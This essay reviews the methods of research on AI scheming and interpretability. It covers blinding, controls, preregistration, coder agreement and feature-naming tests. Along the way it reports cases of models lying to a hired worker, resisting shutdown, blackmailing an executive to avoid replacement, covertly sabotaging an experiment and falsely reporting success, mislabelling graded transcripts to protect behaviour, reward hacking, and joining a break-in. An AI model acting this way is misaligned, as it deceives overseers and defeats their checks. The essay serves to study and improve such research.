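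Their best-known example comes from the system card for GPT-4, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model in 2023. It described GPT-4 pretending to be blind while trying to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. *The New York Times* later retold the story in an article about how AI could destroy humanity. As Summerfield and colleagues point out, a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for GPT-4, which couldn't do so itself. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also hinted that the model should lie or whether GPT-4 came up with the lie on its own.

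The dispute over the chess example is about how to define hacking. Researchers had AI agents play against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and looked for attempts to cheat by altering the stored position. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, and DeepSeek R1 in 8 percent. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 often hacked the game. They object that the study's definition of hacking also included unexpected moves, because an agent might make one intentionally to confuse the engine. But an unexpected move can also be a bad move. Such misclassification matters most when the behavior is rare. If a study of 100 games counted five bad moves as hacks, it would raise a true rate of 74 percent to 79, and a true rate of 8 percent to 13.

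Other studies gave a model two conflicting instructions, such as to solve as many problems as possible and to shut itself down, and reported that it sometimes avoided shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. Nobody would see the model as a danger to humanity if it wavered between desserts. Running a harmless version like this alongside the shutdown test would show how much of the behavior is confusion about which instruction to follow.

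### Cueing, selecting and interpreting

The ape studies and the scheming studies share three faults, and blinding helps more with some than with others. One of them, cueing, happens before there is a transcript to read. Some scheming experiments told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then gave it a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. As with Clever Hans, blinding whoever records the behavior doesn't remove the cue. To measure the cue's effect, researchers have to run the same scenario without it. They can also have someone who doesn't know the hypothesis write the prompts.

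Hiding labels does little to prevent researchers from cherry-picking striking transcripts. Someone looking for the most sinister transcript will pick a sinister one whether or not they can see the labels. Readers need to know how many runs there were, how many contained the behavior, and what rule determined which transcripts were printed.

Blinding helps most with interpretation. In one experiment, a model wrote positive comments about its company's work and was later told to report any unethical requests. It did not mention the request for comments, and the researchers called this spontaneous deception. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may not have considered the request unethical. If readers don't know which transcripts come from the condition expected to produce deception, they have no reason to call the same omission a lie in one group and an oversight in the other. But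 a reader who is too quick to see deception will still overcount it in both groups. Blinding therefore does more to keep bias out of the difference between conditions than out of the rate in either one, which still depends on how deception is defined.

### Objections and replies

Summerfield and colleagues answer eight objections to their argument. The most serious is that scheming could be catastrophic, so researchers should accept weak evidence of it while there is still time to act. They respond that letting the importance of an outcome influence how researchers assess the evidence encourages groupthink and confirmation bias, and that work that isn't credible damages the whole field. People who make this objection also confuse how likely scheming is with how likely it must be to justify a precaution. A lab can reasonably adopt a safeguard against a 1 percent risk of disaster while its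 researchers report the risk as 1 percent and keep the same standard for what counts as scheming.

A second objection is that models sometimes state their intentions plainly in their written reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues call such statements suggestive but warn that the text may only partly reflect the process that produced the answer. They cite experiments in which models that had received a hint acknowledged relying on it in only 20 to 30 percent of cases. These omissions show that the written reasoning is incomplete, but they are weaker evidence that a plan stated there is fictional. If a model writes that it will secretly alter a file and then does so, the action corroborates the text. A stated intention is easier to dismiss as role-play when no matching action follows.

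"Lessons from a Chimp" uses a tennis example to answer those who defend anecdotes as evidence of a worst case. A player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out once could have made a mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls would show cheating. The paper concedes that ape abilities were static while AI is improving quickly, and that running every possible control could delay a study until it is no longer useful. It still argues that the field favors speed too heavily.

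A co-author of four of the criticized papers agreed with much of this but argued that the need for controls depends on a study's purpose. Controls are essential if researchers want to know how likely a model is to misbehave, because instructions can induce almost any tendency. If they want to know whether a model is capable of something, a single demonstration can be enough, provided the behavior is too sophisticated to occur by chance. In red-teaming, where researchers search for failures in a safety process, one counterexample is enough to refute a claim such as "the model always follows its specification".

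This is a good defense of searching for failures, and it would cover much of the work that Summerfield and colleagues criticize. But interpretation is still a problem. A transcript refutes "always" only if it contains a real violation, and deciding whether it does may require the same judgment about intent.

The reply also objected to how the critics described Anthropic's blackmail study, in which models used an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. The critics wrote that the researchers "admit" in supplementary material that they designed the scenario to encourage unethical behavior. According to the reply, the researchers had prominently described the study as a stress test from the start. The reply also argued that researchers cannot fairly be blamed for every journalist's misreading, and suggested, without discussing the evidence, that the early ape research may have been closer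 to the truth than its critics allow.

The sharpest disagreement was over using words like "belief" and "desire" to describe models. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage reveals little about the person. The reply drew the opposite conclusion from this comparison, arguing that the characters a model plays can have beliefs and desires, and that the safety of the default assistant character matters because people mostly deal with that one. Another researcher added that strategic deception is hard to define without attributing beliefs. The two sides may be closer than they seem, since Summerfield and colleagues accept the word "deception" where experimenters can show that a model gave false information while holding an accurate version.

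### Changing the prompt to find the cause

Several later studies adopted controls like those Summerfield and colleagues recommended. One of the first, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), repeated a test by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior. In the test, a model works through a series of math problems and learns partway that asking for the next one will shut it down. Palisade had found that o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being warned that it must allow the shutdown. The DeepMind study varied the instructions, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version, and counted how often the model immediately asked for the next problem, allowing itself to be shut down.

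| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Warning that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Statement that the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task is complete | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted anything other than compliance as noncompliance, including saving work or submitting answers early, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The 7 percent compliance rate therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 percent of runs. With the clear statement of priority, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and zero in 500 with a rate of up to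 about 0.6 percent.

Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained most of the resistance and that the test provided little evidence of a drive for self-preservation, though the researchers did not rule out a mild preference for survival. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify its own reasoning, and people checked a sample. In 33 percent of the noncompliant runs under the original instructions, the reasoning mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Fewer runs were noncompliant with a warning, but 89 percent of those mentioned it.

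Not everyone accepted the conclusion. Some resistance remained after Palisade clarified the instructions, and Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than DeepMind's. One critic argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is the very behavior safety researchers fear, since a model can achieve almost any goal more easily while it is running. An explicit order may override this reasoning, so compliance doesn't show that the reasoning was absent. Another critic found the original warning clear enough, because a student told to give up their pen if someone tries to take it would not normally hide it.

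The experiment only partly separates these views. Removing the conflict between instructions removed the resistance, which is good evidence that the conflict caused it. The experiment does not show whether a model would resist for the sake of a goal that came from its training rather than its prompt. Blinding the transcript readers would not have settled either question.

Later results were also mixed. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. But Dawn Song, whose team had found models protecting other models from shutdown, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language. The DeepMind result therefore cannot rule out scheming in other experiments.

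Researchers have since begun to automate this kind of test. Prism, a tool that runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has one AI agent propose competing hypotheses about an evaluation, while others suggest changes to the prompt, run each version and compare the transcripts. In a trial on the blackmail scenario, it tested whether GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive because the instructions praised working independently. Removing that praise did not reduce blackmail, but it seemed to make the threats less direct. The share of direct threats fell from 80 to 56 percent in a small sample of 25.

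Prism then planned to compare three versions of the prompt: the original, one without the encouragement, and a placebo that replaced the encouragement with a neutral sentence of similar length about who maintained the workspace. The placebo would show whether any edit had the same effect as removing the encouragement. Gupta and colleagues had no such control when they told graders what would happen to low-scoring models.

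The trial also showed that the scoring was too narrow. Small changes to the prompt led GPT-4.1 to blackmail more indirectly, for instance by asking an ally to apply the pressure, and the built-in scorers missed these cases because they looked for a threat in an email to the victim. A blinded grader can still miss behavior that its definition leaves out. To blind the analyst, Prism's configuration labels the groups of transcripts A, B and C, but the file paths next to those labels contain the words "placebo", "treatment" and "control", which would unblind an analyst that could see them.

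### Choosing which transcripts to show

A year after *Lessons from a Chimp*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) were open about how they chose the examples in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report on Anthropic's alignment blog. They deliberately searched for failures, revised the scenarios as they went, and began each case study with the clearest transcript they had found. They then ran each of the main scenarios 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 classify the results.

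In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a crucial file with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. It sabotaged the experiment covertly in 11 of its 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one run, and the other ten models in none of their 200. By the kind of interval Lynch and colleagues use, 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 34 to 74 percent, and zero out of 20 with a rate as high as 16 percent. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on these figures because they developed the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

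These counts are a better response to the complaint about anecdotes than the single transcript. The choice of transcript is still a little misleading, because a reader who saw only that main example would not know that Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues took the example from the other eight. They explain this choice and report that covert sabotage was about as common in runs with such remarks (7 of 12) as in runs without them (4 of 8).

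Lynch and colleagues also found that a model reading transcripts may have its own reasons to misreport them. They gave model graders 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI models. The graders only had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the right answer was always no. When told that a "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 was wrong in 74.4 percent of calls. When a "yes" would discourage the refusals instead, it was wrong in only 3.3 percent. In some of the written reasoning, the grader acknowledged the refusal and then chose the false label to protect that behavior.

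This effect is far larger than the one Gupta and colleagues found with older graders, but the transcripts had been selected for values that Claude models tend to defend. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1 percent of calls under the first prompt, and it might do worse on transcripts that involved its own values. A stricter definition reduced the wrong answers of another grader, Claude Mythos Preview, from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, but that model then returned no usable label in 75.6 percent of calls, mostly because it refused. Hiding the intended use of the labels would be safer than relying on the definition alone, although a grader might still infer the use from the rest of the prompt.

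### Motives in a real break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had written a scenario inviting them to do it, so the objection that researchers staged the misbehavior is much weaker here. The tasks did contribute, since many were impossible to solve as intended, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. Investigators still had to work out what roughly 700 agents had been trying to achieve.

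METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had to delegate most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents tagged the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and each agent could receive several tags. They tagged 97 as interested in the program that scored the tasks, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators say they did not have time to inspect these classifications carefully.

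METR acknowledges weaknesses in its transcript readers. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When one agent submitted malicious code with an innocent-looking description, the AI analyst did not say explicitly that this was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. In a separate search for agents that had considered alerting a human, the classifier returned ten cases, but METR considered only three to six of them genuine. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misrepresented what it read.

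These AI readers seem to have been too charitable, whereas the human critics of scheming research worried about readers being too suspicious. Hiding the models' names might reduce any favoritism a reader has toward models like itself, but it would not stop the reader from being persuaded by the reasoning in a transcript.

The motive figures also lack a comparison group. Of 100 attackers, 97 wanted to learn about the scorer, but agents that stayed out may have wanted the same thing, so the figure does not show that this is why the attackers joined. More than 90 percent of the agents active on the shared message board took part, which leaves few to compare them with. A reader could still tag the transcripts of those few, along with records from before the attack. If the attack were removed from all the transcripts, the reader could tag them without knowing which agents had joined.

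### Fixing the outcome in advance

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, the main outcome and the analysis before collecting the data. This makes it harder to choose a favorable result afterwards, a problem that hiding the labels from a transcript reader does not address. Summerfield and colleagues listed preregistration among the tools that might help. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used it in 17 experiments on whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and their instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass the tests.

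In one experiment with teams, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those whose records contained only honest work. A single sentence could also act as a cue. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents in teams that had neither that sentence nor any earlier work to look at cheated in 4 of 68.

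The coding of outcomes was blinded. A program first flagged possible cheats. Language models that didn't know the experimental condition then read every flagged submission and a random 10 percent of the rest, in shuffled order. Cheating meant code that named specific test inputs, adjusted a value, against the rules, to satisfy a test, or changed the test file. In all but the last experiment, a submission counted as cheating only if the program flagged it and a blind reader confirmed it. The readers confirmed only 78 percent of the flags in the first experiment but, after revisions to the program, at least 99.4 percent in each of the next six experiments. The last experiment counted submissions that passed the faulty test, as its protocol had specified.

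Vaid does not report in the main text how often two readers agreed. Vaid stored the protocols in the project's own repository and promised to release them on publication, but an outside registry would give stronger proof of when they were written. Still, the outcome is unusually clear for a study of scheming. The gap is 94 to 4 percent and the definition requires no judgment about motives, so reader bias is unlikely to explain the main result.

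### A blinded protocol for transcripts

Suppose researchers want to know whether mentioning an upcoming shutdown makes a model more likely to hide what it does. They could run 50 trials with a sentence about the shutdown and 50 with a neutral sentence of the same length, then proceed as follows.

1. Before the main trials, they write a codebook, a fixed set of definitions, and test it on separate transcripts. It counts a run as "concealed" if the model takes a forbidden action and omits it from its next report. Whether the reasoning mentions hiding the action is a separate question.
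2. A colleague who will not read for the study replaces the condition labels with random numbers, masks the added sentence wherever the model repeats it, and shuffles all 100 transcripts together.
3. Two coders read every transcript independently. They first judge the actions with the reasoning hidden, then read the reasoning and answer the separate question.
4. The colleague calculates how well the coders agreed. A third coder, also blinded, settles the disagreements.
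5. Only then does the colleague reveal the conditions. The researchers compare the two rates and choose their printed examples at random from each category.

The coders' verdicts on concealment might look like this:

| | Coder B: concealed | Coder B: not concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: concealed | 15 | 5 |
| Coder A: not concealed | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 85 of the 100 transcripts, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, corrects for this:

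κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.85, and p_e is the agreement expected if each coder had assigned the same number of each verdict at random. Coder A chose "concealed" for 20 percent of the transcripts and coder B for 25 percent, so p_e is (0.20 × 0.25) + (0.80 × 0.75), or 0.65. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Many researchers would call this moderate agreement and tighten the codebook before relying on it.

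Correcting for chance agreement matters more when the behavior is rare, as scheming usually is. Suppose two coders read 100 transcripts. Both find concealment in one, coder A alone finds it in two others, coder B alone finds it in three, and neither finds it in the remaining 94. They agree 95 percent of the time, but kappa is only 0.26, because two coders who almost always answer "no" will agree on most transcripts by chance.

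Even a high kappa would not show that the coders were right. Two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol might agree closely because both classified the agents' behavior too charitably. Pairing a person with a model, or using models from different companies, makes it less likely that the coders share a bias.

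## Reading features inside a network: the test with untrained models

A transcript contains only what a model wrote, and written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. So interpretability researchers examine the network itself and try to match its internal activity to human concepts. That activity consists of numbers, so a person or program has to supply the words that describe it.

### How a feature gets its name

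A language model represents each token, which is a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give the standard version:

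h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the activity at one token, h is the list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from h. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the W and b terms to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁ as small as possible. The first part penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes feature activity, so most features stay at zero most of the time. Training doesn't refer to any concepts, so each new feature is identified only by a number.

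To name a feature, a researcher runs a large collection of text through the network, gathers the passages that activate the feature most, and looks for what they have in common. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually use a language model to draft the descriptions.

The wording of a feature's description leaves a lot of room for interpretation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives some examples. One feature's three strongest passages all contained the word "papers": abrasive papers, papers in need of proofreading, and the papers for a vehicle. Llama 3.1 70B, the model that wrote the descriptions, connected the feature with written documents, research and education, which leaves out the abrasive papers. Another feature's strongest passages contained "Stark", in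 Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Llama described it as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. Unlike Llama, a researcher who hopes to find a particular concept has a reason to prefer the grander wording.

Expectations can also affect which passages the describer sees. The examples that activate a feature most strongly show it only at its extreme, and many other examples may activate it weakly. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that the strongest examples can be unrepresentative, and that a small change in the cutoff for "active" can replace many of them and change what the feature appears to mean.

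The choice of features matters most when a researcher is looking for something specific. If one description in a thousand mentions deception by chance, an autoencoder with 16,000 features will have about 16 "deception features" to choose from. The search is even easier for someone who already knows the answer. Investigators in the UK sandbagging exercise were in this position when they tried sparse autoencoders after unblinding.

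Even a sensible feature name can mislead about a particular passage. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) give an example in which the most active features on a sentence seem to be about cultivating a pathogen, but after a slight paraphrase they seem to be about workplace culture. Ladner and Althoff also measured how many of the 20 most active features survived when they replaced one word with a synonym chosen to cause trouble. Averaged across layers, the two versions shared 37 percent of all the features on their two lists in GPT-2 (about 11 of the 20) and 78 percent in Gemma 2 2B (about 17 or 18). Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2's next-token prediction also changed in 21 percent of the one-word paraphrases.

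### Scoring a description automatically

Researchers can test a description by checking whether it predicts when the feature will be active. The version that Wang and colleagues used has three steps:

1. A model grader reads passages that activate the feature and writes a description.
2. The grader receives new passages and predicts, from the description, which ones activate the feature.
3. A program compares the predictions with the feature's real activity and calculates the share that were correct.

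For M new passages, the score is

score = (1/M) × Σ 1[ŷ_m = y_m]

where y_m is 1 if passage m activates the feature and 0 if it doesn't, ŷ_m is the grader's prediction, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

Suppose a feature responds to the word "papers", and the grader describes it as "documents used in research and education". Four of ten new passages contain the word and activate the feature. The predictions might look like this:

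| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted active | 3 | 1 |
| Predicted inactive | 1 | 5 |

The grader misses a passage about abrasive papers and raises a false alarm over one about a thesis. Its score is (3 + 5) / 10, or 0.8. The less interesting description "the word 'papers'" would score 1.0. Always predicting "inactive" would score 0.6, or 0.9 if only one passage in ten activated the feature. The score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of passages. Heap and colleagues instead reported AUROC, the probability that the grader ranks a randomly chosen active example above a randomly chosen inactive one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the mix.

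Testing a description on new passages prevents it from succeeding only because it fits the passages it came from. But the test checks only what activates the feature, so a description can pass without covering what the feature does. A feature taken from layer 8 doesn't depend on any later layer, so scrambling all the later layers would destroy the model's ability to write but leave the feature's score unchanged.

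Wang and colleagues tested whether features with good descriptions are useful for controlling a model. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and scored each autoencoder's feature descriptions. They then steered each model by adding a feature's direction to its internal activity as it wrote, and a model grader rated whether the text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The rankings of the autoencoders by description score and by steering score had a Kendall correlation of 0.30 (95 percent interval 0.16 to 0.42), so they agreed on the order of about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

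When Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions, the correlation fell to about zero. This selection narrows the range of effects, which can by itself weaken a correlation. The original 0.30 is therefore the fairer estimate, but it is still too weak for a good description to count as evidence of a feature's influence.

### Networks that have learned nothing

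Heap and colleagues tested whether automated scores could distinguish a trained network from one with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also released the weights from before training. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and Heap and colleagues compared five versions:

| Version | Weights and inputs |
|---|---|
| Trained | The finished model |
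| Step 0 | The original random weights, from before training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | New random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | The same, except that the embeddings, the numbers that first represent each token, keep their trained values |
| Noise control | The trained weights, but with a new random embedding every time a token occurs |

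For each version, they trained sparse autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text, at every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest. Each autoencoder allowed 32 active features at a time. They drew 100 features at random from each one, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and took the tests. In the main test, called fuzzing, Llama received passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature.

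With the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained version overlapped with those for the versions with random weights, while the noise control stayed near chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the network's activity were also broadly similar for trained and random weights. The pattern was similar in a second kind of prediction test, and when Heap and colleagues trained some autoencoders on a billion tokens. The "papers" and "Stark" features both came from networks with random weights.

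An untrained network can have features with accurate names because text is already highly structured. The network converts the word "papers" to the same initial numbers every time. Its random layers transform those numbers, but "papers" usually remains distinguishable from other words, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it and a grader can describe that feature correctly. The noise control removes this consistency, which explains its low scores.

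Algebra shows why random weights need not destroy the structure. Suppose z lists the strengths of many possible concepts, only a few of them active, and a matrix D packs them into a shorter list of numbers, x = Dz. Researchers call this packing superposition. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which contains the same few active concepts packed differently. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make activity look sparser than the input was, but they left open whether this or the preserved superposition matters more in Pythia.

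However, the gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier research had found that automated scores separated trained from random one-layer networks quite well. Another earlier study used autoencoders and found considerably more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the data, because a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily as rare as a particular word.

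They also found a measure that did distinguish the networks. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to "papers" has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has H = 3. In the trained network, H rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represented more abstract concepts, while in the random networks it tended to stay lower. The random networks' features were also harder to describe when they responded to more tokens, but some features in the trained network responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Those features are the study's best evidence that the autoencoders had found something the network had learned, but the average scores didn't reveal them.

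Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found anything meaningful in trained networks. They do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing meaningful. They tested one family of models on one dataset, used one model to write the descriptions, and acknowledge that H does not measure abstractness directly.

### Why a random network is like a placebo

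The random network serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial, which shows how much patients improve without the active ingredient. Here, the active ingredient is the network's learning. The text, the autoencoder's design, the describer and the scoring all stay the same, so the random network's score shows how high a network that has learned nothing can score under this procedure.

A control, like a placebo, has to resemble the treatment closely. If Heap and colleagues had used only the noise control, the trained network would have looked impressive, since its features scored far above chance. Comparing it with networks that had random weights but consistent embeddings removed most of that advantage. The way the weights were randomized also mattered. On several measures, the re-randomized versions, whose weights matched the scale of the trained ones, resembled the trained model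 more closely than the step-0 version did.

Raters who don't know which network a feature came from cannot favor the trained one, but they will still give high marks to a description that predicts well. "The word 'papers'" accurately describes a feature in a random network, and blinding should not lower its score. If a study includes only a trained network, blinded ratings can't show that a random one would have done as well.

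When people rate the features, comparing them with features from an untrained network is not enough without blinding, because a rater who knows that a feature came from a trained network may look harder for a deep meaning. Researchers could shuffle features from trained and untrained networks together, have people name and rate them without knowing which kind of network each came from, and only then compare the two groups.

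### Blind ratings of feature images

Zhou and colleagues used blinding without such a placebo. They studied DINOv3, a model that processes images, and compared three ways of creating pictures that activate one of its features. MACO adjusts an image to activate the feature as strongly as possible. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce such pictures. EnergyDPS, their own method, guides an image generator directly toward pictures that activate the feature while keeping them close to natural images.

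They randomly selected 100 features that could be strongly activated and adjusted the methods so that the pictures activated them to similar degrees. Four people and two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, saw a set of four pictures for each feature and method, without method names or text labels. They wrote a short description of what the pictures had in common and rated the set from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for clearer shared concepts and more informative images. The average ratings were:

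| Method | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

Raters could not see the method names, so they could not prefer a set of images because it was labeled EnergyDPS. They may still have recognized the method from the images, because MACO often produces fine, noisy patterns and EnergyDPS produces natural-looking scenes. The rating also combined how clear the concept was with how informative the images were, so raters may have given attractive images some credit for their appearance.

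Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the raters' descriptions differed in meaning, giving more weight to descriptions of highly rated sets. EnergyDPS had the lowest variance, at 0.2505, but DiffExplainer was close behind at 0.2643. Such agreement is weak evidence that a description is right. An image generator trained on natural pictures tends to produce recognizable objects, and six raters can agree that they see a wing even if the feature responds to a curve found in wings. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favor natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model. Applying the method to an untrained vision model would show how often it produces a convincing theme when the model has learned nothing.

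Blinded raters can establish that one set of pictures conveys a clearer idea than another. To find out whether the network uses that idea, researchers have to intervene, for example by strengthening or removing the feature and checking whether the model's behavior changes as they would expect from the feature's name. They should write down their prediction first and compare the result with an equally large change in a random direction, since almost any large enough change will affect what a model does. Whoever judges the output should not know which change produced it.

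Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested how useful neurons were for detecting harmful text and steering models. They chose the neurons partly from the passages that activated them most strongly and from automated descriptions. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Successful steering shows only that a neuron can influence the output when someone manipulates it, not that it does so in ordinary use.

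### Turning internal activity into text

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely and toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading transcripts may catch fewer problems. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

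One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. A verbalizer receives the model's internal activity at one token and writes a short explanation, and a reconstructor tries to recover the original numbers from that explanation alone. Nobody knows what the activity really encodes, so Anthropic cannot check the explanations directly and trains the verbalizer to write ones that allow an accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure this as

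FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activity)

An FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee that the plain reading of an explanation is true, and neither does a high score for a feature's description. The two models probably did not develop a private code, because paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly. A bigger problem was that the explanations often made plainly false claims about the input text, and the rate of these claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. General themes were right more often than specific details. For example, an explanation of a text about Korean historical records might correctly identify the subject but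 name a source that was not in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. This is sensible, but readers must still decide what counts as a theme. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 received a wrong answer from a calculation tool and reported the right answer without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Someone looking for scheming could have quoted the same explanations as proof. Giving readers these explanations mixed with others from ordinary runs, without saying which were which, would show whether they find deception equally often in both.

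The most convincing checks use evidence from outside the explanation. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Researchers then found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it and applying the corresponding change to the model. In one test, Claude was asked for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in internal activity, and applied that change to the model. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than after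 a random change, which is good evidence that the explanation captured something that influenced the answer. A similar edit to a planned rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

Researchers cannot directly check whether a model privately suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed how obvious the tests were and looked for a matching change in the explanations. They counted a transcript as "aware" if a model grader found a reference to testing in the explanation for any of 50 tokens sampled from it. More than 5 percent of transcripts were aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. Of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, 2 were aware, and both were about designing evaluations. When the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, the share of aware transcripts fell or stayed the same in all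 11 evaluations they tried, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These comparisons are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the exact percentages. Each transcript has 50 explanations, and one is enough to mark it as aware, so a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 explanations would wrongly mark about 5 percent of transcripts. The sampling can also miss real cases. In the blackmail scenario, awareness of being tested appeared more often in the model's writing than in the explanations, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens covered only a small part of a long response.

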